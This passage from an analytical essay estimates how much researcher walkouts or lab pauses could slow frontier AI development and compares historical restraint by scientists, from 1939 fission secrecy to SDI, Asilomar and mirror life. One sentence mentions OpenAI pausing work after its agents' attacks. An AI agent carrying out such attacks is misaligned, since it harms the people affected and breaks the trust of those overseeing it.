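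One lab can replace lost researchers more easily than the whole industry can. A single lab can recruit from its rivals, which moves the shortage to them. If every lab lost 30% of its researchers at once, they would have to recruit from outside the frontier and train people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports several estimates of the number of relevant researchers. The lowest, for technical staff at frontier companies, are in the thousands, and the paper treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. The labs could therefore find people to hire, but few with experience of the largest training runs.

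Some researchers who leave a lab keep working on AI elsewhere. A researcher who joins a competitor doesn't reduce the industry's total labour, and one who founds a new lab, as Ilya Sutskever did, may add another competitor.

Two corrections for how much each person contributes work in opposite directions. The first makes a walkout less effective, because each extra member adds less as a research team grows. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that two teams may duplicate work, and that some steps must wait for earlier ones however many people are available. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that useful labour grows with the number of staff to the power of 0.7 in companies of 800 to 4,000 people. On that assumption, losing 30% of the staff removes only 22% of the useful labour. If a is 0.5, speed then falls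 by 12%.

The second correction raises the estimated effect of a walkout if the lab's best researchers join it. Greenblatt and Lifland think that the quality of a lab's best researchers matters more than that of its median researcher. In an invented example, the top 50 people in a lab of 1,000 supply a third of its useful labour. If 300 people leave, the lab's speed falls by 11% if none of the top 50 are among them and by 30% if all of them are. Who leaves can therefore matter as much as whether chips can replace people. This gives some support to Alex Turner's view that Google would have noticed ten irreplaceable people more than 100 ordinary engineers.

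Deaths of leading scientists in other fields offer some evidence of how much progress slows when top researchers leave. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by a modest but lasting 5–8%. Later work by Azoulay and other colleagues found that outsiders then moved into the dead scientists' fields and published more there. Outsiders can't do the same with a frontier lab's secret methods, and if ten top researchers resigned together, fewer people would be left to take over than if one died. But colleagues adapt, and a lab can promote a deputy who already knows the work.

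### Automation reduces the leverage of staff

All these figures assume that people do the research. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

AI's effect on staff leverage depends on whether it assists researchers or replaces them. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates that AI makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive if it increases their code output eightfold. If every researcher is 2.8 times as productive, losing 30% of them still removes 30% of the labour, so this kind of assistance does not weaken a walkout.

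When AI can work without human researchers, human and AI labour add together. If AI supplies half of a lab's research labour and 30% of the human researchers leave, the lab loses 15% of its total labour and progress slows by 8%. If AI supplies nine tenths and the same share leaves, progress slows by 1.5%, and an advance that would have taken 12 months arrives less than a week late.

Labour's share of spending would also fall, and *a* would fall with it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes on computing power, because that share should rise as AI takes over people's work. Some of that shift has begun. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

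For now, researchers could slow progress considerably if many of them stopped. Chan and colleagues think progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. Under the simple formula with a = 0.5, 12 months of progress would then take 38 months. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has been raising research productivity by about 9%. They think that figure is rising, but it would have to reach at least 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

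Automation may also concentrate researchers' leverage in fewer people before removing it entirely. If AI does everything except choose the research direction and judge surprising results, the few people who do those things become harder to replace. A handful of senior scientists could then still delay a project by stopping work, but a walkout by junior engineers would achieve little.

### When whole companies stop

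If a leading company stops completely, its computing power goes unused too, and hiring replacements can't help. The frontier then stays where it is until the next company catches up. If that company keeps going, the delay equals the time it was behind.

The AI Futures Project put that lag at zero to two months among the top American companies. One reader of its assessment replied that it no longer made sense to call any company ahead, since different companies lead in different areas. A stop by one American lab would therefore delay progress very little unless its rivals reacted.

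A stop by all the American labs would cause a longer delay. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open-weight models lag four months behind the best closed models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up can take longer than the measured lag because the follower has been learning from the leader's published research and released models, and because it usually has less computing power. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power over China.

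Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. But such comparisons cover only public models. American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so Chinese models are probably further behind than leaderboards suggest.

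The delay continues to grow after the follower catches up if it works more slowly than the leaders did. Suppose the leaders halt for 12 months, and a follower takes six months to catch up and then advances at half the leaders' old speed. The frontier does not advance for the first six months, then gains three months' worth of progress in the next six, so the pause delays progress by nine months. If the follower had relied heavily on copying and needed the whole year to catch up, the delay would be 12 months.

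Rivals may also change speed when a competitor stops. Gan models a race for a commercial prize during the "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. Two racing labs take 27.7 months, partly because each has one fewer rival to beat. Much of the slowdown comes from assuming that the total danger is the same with two labs as with three, so each remaining lab bears more of it. If the danger from each lab is fixed instead, they slow down much less. A rule that set one pace for all three labs would stretch the period to 69 months.

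### Who remains

A walkout also changes the makeup of a lab's staff. In a lab of 1,000 people, 300 might be cautious enough to object to a dangerous training run. If 200 of those 300 resign, 100 cautious people remain among 800, and their share falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the lab then hires 200 replacements, of whom one in ten is cautious, the share becomes 12%. The delay ends once the lab is back at full strength, but its staff remains less cautious than before the walkout.

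This selection effect gives worried employees a serious reason to stay. Before anyone left, the 300 could have threatened to leave together, which would have delayed a 12-month advance by more than two months if a is 0.5 and the lab hired no replacements. If the remaining 100 left, the delay would be only about 25 days. A worried employee is also less likely to be present when someone decides whether an evaluation result is alarming. If the people who left did safety research, the lab may build models nearly as fast as before and understand them less well.

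Critics of staying reply that employees who stay give the lab labour and legitimacy. The labour is substantial when many people are involved. The 200 who resigned had been adding about 12% to the lab's speed. Legitimacy is harder to measure. Recruits, customers and officials may reasonably infer that the danger can't be so great if the experts who worry about it still work there. An employee who stays and objects in public provides less of this reassurance than one who stays and keeps quiet.

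One ordinary researcher's labour hardly affects the pace of progress. When one person in 1,000 leaves, speed falls by 0.05%, which delays a year's progress by about four and a half hours. Whether to stay should therefore depend mainly on what the researcher could do with the job or with a public resignation. A safety researcher whose project would end without them has a good case for staying. The case is much weaker for someone who trains larger models, has no say in how the lab uses them and never objects. The argument for staying also depends on managers sometimes listening, since losing 200 of 300 objectors makes no difference if the chief executive would have ignored them all.

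### What a few months could be worth

Extra time makes AI safer only if somebody uses it to reduce the danger. Gan reports that Amodei has argued slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Gan therefore uses the AI Futures Project's judgements to infer how much danger a month of safety research removes. In the project's worked example, the chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff is 75% at full speed, and government caps on each company's risk cut it to about 40%. For a 12-month pause to achieve the same reduction, an ordinary month of safety research has to remove 8.3% of the danger that lies ahead. At that rate, three extra months would remove about 23% of it, and six months about 40%. These figures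 show how much a short delay could help if the group's judgements are right, but they are not evidence that delay would work, because the calculation assumes it does.

Gan's model of the race, applied to the walkout, predicts a modest benefit. A 16% loss of speed would stretch the 18 months to about 20 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to roughly 71%. A year's delay would lower it to 47%. Both results depend on safety research continuing at its usual rate. If many safety researchers joined the walkout, some or all of the benefit would disappear.

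Delay can even increase the total danger. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down adds months of the first danger without reducing the second. By this reasoning, someone who thinks safety research is useless has no reason to want the same system built more slowly.

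When the AI Futures Project called for the United States and China to agree on a temporary pause while the industry builds safeguards, accelerationists dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity, Semafor reported. If the risk is close to zero, a delay deprives people of months of useful technology and protects them from very little.

It also matters when the delay happens. Safety researchers may learn more from an extra month with models close to the dangerous ones, since lessons from earlier systems may not carry over. If those lessons do carry over, an early month protects every later stage. Otherwise, the extra months may be most useful after AI takes over the research, when staff have less power to slow progress.

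## Earlier cases of scientists holding back

Since 1939 scientists have tried several times to hold back work they thought dangerous. Some wanted only to keep results from an enemy, while others wanted the work itself to stop. The famous attempts are a skewed sample, because a line of research that everyone quietly dropped leaves few records. But they show how real groups behaved when a member refused to join, whereas people who model races have to assume that behavior.

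### Nuclear fission: a secret that failed, then held

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms split, or fission, when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews. Under the plan, physicists could keep experimenting and would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them while friendly laboratories exchanged manuscripts.

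Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" to the proposal to delay publication. He doubted that a chain reaction would work and thought publication basic to scientific morality. In March, a few days after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, he agreed to abide by the wish of the majority and had Columbia's papers delayed. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Bostrom and colleagues recommended much the same rule of deferring to the majority 77 years later.

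Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) refused, and one refusal was enough because only his team in Paris and the Columbia group were doing the crucial experiment, which looked for the neutrons that fission releases. In April he cabled, "my opinion is to publish now". Columbia then released its papers too, after a delay of less than a month. Joliot's next paper put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

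Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, attributes Joliot's refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power. The team shared the Americans' alarm about Hitler, though they thought a bomb was many years away. But they found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Szilard had written in February to say that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more plausible.

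A second attempt to restrict publication on fission succeeded in June 1940, as France was falling. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about it, with no government involvement. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

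Shortly before Breit's scheme began, Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But that June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission.

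Frontier AI resembles fission in 1939 in that a few groups lead and each expects the others to continue. But the physicists kept knowledge from an enemy while continuing their work, and many of them went on to build the bomb. The AI equivalent is a lab that stops publishing its methods but keeps training models.

### Los Alamos after the German threat had gone

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that by late 1944 it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Los Alamos employed thousands of people, but Rotblat is the only scientist widely known to have left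 for this reason.

Colleagues who had also joined because of Germany gave Rotblat several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by shortening the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He was writing about private conversations some 40 years later, so this is an impression rather than a count.

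Rotblat's colleagues could not easily follow his example, because they didn't know why he had left. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that its main claims were fabricated, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

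Los Alamos is the closest historical test of the claim that people build dangerous technology only because a rival will. Almost everyone there kept working after Germany was no longer a competitor. The test is imperfect, since many staff may not have known in 1944 that the German project had failed, and the war with Japan gave them a new reason to finish. But nobody could have missed Germany's surrender in May 1945. If AI researchers behaved the same way, most would keep working even after a competitor had verifiably stopped, unless their managers halted the work.

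In July 1945 Farrington Daniels, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, had his section chiefs poll their staff about using the bomb. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes from about two thirds of the academic staff in the divisions polled.

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
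| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The same votes can be cited as evidence for restraint or against it. About 85% of voters wanted something more restrained than immediate full use, but 87% chose an option that allowed eventual full use on Japan. The most popular option was also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration" could mean bombing a military target. Only 19 people (13%) ruled out military use.

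Daniels asked about using a weapon, not building it, and by July 1945 the scientists had already done almost all the work they could have refused to do. That month Szilard and 69 co-signers, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed public terms. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. An AI company owns its finished model, so it has more control over it than those scientists had over the bomb. Its employees have much less control than the company does, and their refusal would also have the most effect before the model was finished.

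### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge among academic scientists and engineers. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", in the wording reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS). Each promise applied at once, however many others signed, unlike the conditional pledge proposed for AI researchers. John Kogut, one of the organisers, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the overriding reason for the pledge was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely.

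Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). In January 1988, Steve Nadis wrote in Science for the People, a magazine sympathetic to the boycott, that more than 7,000 people had signed in the United States and 12,000 worldwide. At least half the faculty had signed in each of 112 American departments. No statement by AI staff about the dangers of the technology has come close to that share. About 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the much milder *Pacing the Frontier*.

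SDI carried on without the signatories. Its office for university research had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them. Even if the pledge had already cut the number of applicants from 6,000 to 3,000, the office would still have had ten proposals for every grant. It may have lost some of the best people. James Ionson, who ran the office, had said he wanted the most brilliant minds in the country, but according to Nadis he later held that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one.

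The signatories included most of the leading academic physicists, but not most of the people who could work on SDI. Ionson said most of them worked in fields irrelevant to SDI. Another official, Simon Worden, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic, and he believed only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed. Both men had an interest in playing down the boycott. Still, a professor who had never planned to apply for SDI money gave up nothing by refusing it, and industry and the weapons laboratories had their own staff to do the research.

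Scientists at government and industrial laboratories wrote a separate letter, which more than 2,100 people signed. They asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not promise to refuse the work. One organiser, Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories, said that for such employees a pledge not to work on SDI "is the same as saying you want to quit your job". Frontier-lab staff are in the same position, whereas a professor could turn down SDI money and remain a physicist. *Discursive Choices*, a later study of the boycott, argues that the scientists challenged military-funded research while shaping identities that still fitted existing institutions.

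A few people made a larger sacrifice. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Richard Ruquist, a physicist who had spent 27 years in defence research, calculated in 1986 that the shield would be inherently vulnerable. He kept working on it because deployment seemed decades away, and left his well-paid job only after the defence secretary announced that a system would come within five to ten years. AI researchers who think the danger is distant may also put off deciding whether to leave until a dangerous system is nearly ready.

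Congress kept funding SDI but never gave as much as the president requested. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that appropriations between 1985 and 1993 averaged 29% below requests. The programme still spent $30.4 billion, including Energy Department money. The Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Program Blooms as Cold War Fades* (1991) put funding for 1992 at a record $4.15 billion. By then President Bush had narrowed the aim to stopping limited attacks. In May 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the defence secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the organisation that ran SDI, and the United States never deployed the shield.

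The pledge may have contributed to the lower budgets. SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, said in 1986 that the campaign was "having a lot of impact", although a spokesman for his office claimed a year later that it had had none. A congressional aide told Nadis that he couldn't separate the boycott's effect from that of the many other scientific criticisms of the programme. The auditors also called the budget requests unrealistic, so Congress would probably have cut them anyway. If the pledge had an effect, it was by helping opponents in Congress rather than by leaving SDI short of scientists.

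Refusing was also easier for the signatories than it is for AI staff, because most physicists expected the shield to fail. In a random survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society, about two thirds thought SDI was unlikely to be able to protect the whole population. Frontier models work and make money, so refusing to build them means giving up much more. Respondents opposed deploying SDI by 62% to 23% but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. They could easily separate research from deployment, whereas an AI lab that trains a model for research has already built the system.

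A small group may sometimes have more power than a large one. In 1957, 18 leading West German scientists refused to take part in nuclear weapons work, and Nadis credits them with ending a government bomb project entirely. He probably gives them too much credit, since West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to manufacture such weapons. Still, a government would find it harder to replace a country's few nuclear experts than to find new applicants for a research grant.

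### Pauses in biology

Biologists have had more success with short pauses. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford put off a plan to insert DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into human gut bacteria. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer recombinant DNA experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

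As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, while a few experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded.

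Several conditions made this restraint easier. The request came from leaders of the field who would themselves lose time, it covered only some experiments, and it would last only until scientists had assessed the hazards. There was also little money to be made yet. Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, was founded in 1976. A year later, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved for the purpose. Teams were by then racing to develop a valuable product, but this one breach doesn't prove that competition caused it.

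Influenza researchers paused some experiments in 2012, after the most controversial ones were over. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in people. In January, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, and laboratories with American funding had to wait longer for new government rules. The pause delayed further experiments, but the method did not stay secret because both teams published their results during that year.

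The US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses from October 2014 to December 2017. This pause lasted three times as long as the voluntary one, but it did not bind laboratories with other sources of money. OpenAI's pauses after its agents' attacks resemble the flu researchers' decision, because in both cases the people doing the work stopped after it had produced something alarming and helped decide when to start again.

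A pause can fail even when almost all scientists observe it. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it practical to alter human embryos. That year, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to produce children from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

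He was the kind of holdout that the unilateralist's curse predicts. Many laboratories and fertility clinics had the skills to attempt what he did. If 1,000 groups each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going ahead, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Several American scientists knew about his plans or the pregnancy but did not make them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. The punishment could deter others, but it came after the children were born.

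The harm from He Jiankui's experiment fell on a few families, and other scientists could condemn it and continue to refrain from such work. A group that ignored a norm against building dangerous AI might cause harm that nobody could contain afterwards, so the norm could be inadequate even if 999 groups in 1,000 respected it. But very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so a lone researcher like He is much less likely to cause such harm.

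### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can build it

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms are built from the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite set. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such organisms could endanger life on Earth and recommended that nobody create them. Some of these scientists had hoped to create one themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

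The warning spread quickly. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how the international research community has taken up the subject. The synthetic biologist John Glass said that year that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide which steps towards a mirror organism to allow. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some favour a ban or heavy restrictions on the research.

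No one has broken the norm, but no one is yet able to. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which is meant to give governments a factual basis for discussions that are only beginning, says that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years. Two years of compliance is therefore weak evidence about what scientists will do when the work becomes practical. It does show that they can abandon a goal they had been pursuing when the danger is clear and no industry depends on it.

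AI researchers face a similar problem in deciding which work to rule out, because the work that makes a model useful can also bring a dangerous one closer. But more than a billion people already use the technology they are trying to limit. They may have the best chance of holding back, as the biologists did, on specific capabilities that no lab has yet started to develop or sell.

### Which conditions helped

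The table compares the attempts with frontier AI in 2026. Its entries are rough judgements, and "visibility" means how easily outsiders could tell that someone was continuing the work.

| Case | Capable groups | Commercial reward | Visibility | Backing | Length of pause sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Two for the key experiment | Distant | High once someone published | None | Open-ended | Failed within a month |
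| Fission papers, 1940 | Several in America | Distant | High, through journals | Journal editors | Open-ended, in wartime | Held |
| SDI money, 1985 | Many universities, labs and firms | Large contracts | Mixed, as some work was secret | Government on the other side | Permanent | Most leading physicists refused, but work continued |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories or more | Small at first | Moderate | Scientific leaders, then the main funder | Until experts had assessed the risks | Held for seven months |
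| Bird flu, 2012 | A few specialist laboratories | Small | Moderate | Funders and governments | 60 days | Held for a year |
| Edited babies, 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Moderate | Low | Patchy rules | Open-ended | One known holdout by 2018 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | None yet | Small for whole organisms | Moderate | Early policy discussions | Indefinite | No breach so far |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | About seven labs | Very large | Low for training inside data centres | Mostly voluntary promises | From weeks to indefinite | Pauses of days to weeks |

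Szilard's plan failed in 1939 even though only two groups mattered. Joliot, who led one of them, doubted that others would comply and wouldn't join. In 1974, a much larger number of biology laboratories kept to the pause after a public request from people they knew and respected. The heads of the leading American AI labs could make a similar request, but Szilard's plan also had distinguished supporters, and they weren't enough to bring in both groups.

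None of the pauses that held required an industry to stop improving a product that already earned it billions, as a pause in AI would. Of the earlier cases, SDI offered the largest immediate rewards, and plenty of people replaced those who refused to work on it, much as other companies took over Google's part of Project Maven.

Successful restraint often depended on someone who controlled a necessary resource. Breit needed journal editors to cooperate, and the NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored its rules. Journal editors have no such power over AI companies, which can train and sell a model without publishing any research. Suppliers of advanced chips are a closer equivalent, and Carlsmith's hopes for an international agreement depend largely on them.

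The length of the pause also mattered, although there are too few cases to separate its effect from those of other factors. Recombinant DNA researchers and flu researchers agreed to stop for a limited time or purpose and then decided what to do next. The record therefore better supports asking AI labs to pause for a few months than expecting them to stop voluntarily for decades. Even a short pause requires a way to resume work safely. At Asilomar, biologists could combine physical barriers they already knew how to build, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, with weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. AI researchers can isolate a model from the internet, but they don't yet have a reliable way to show that a much more capable one is safe to use.
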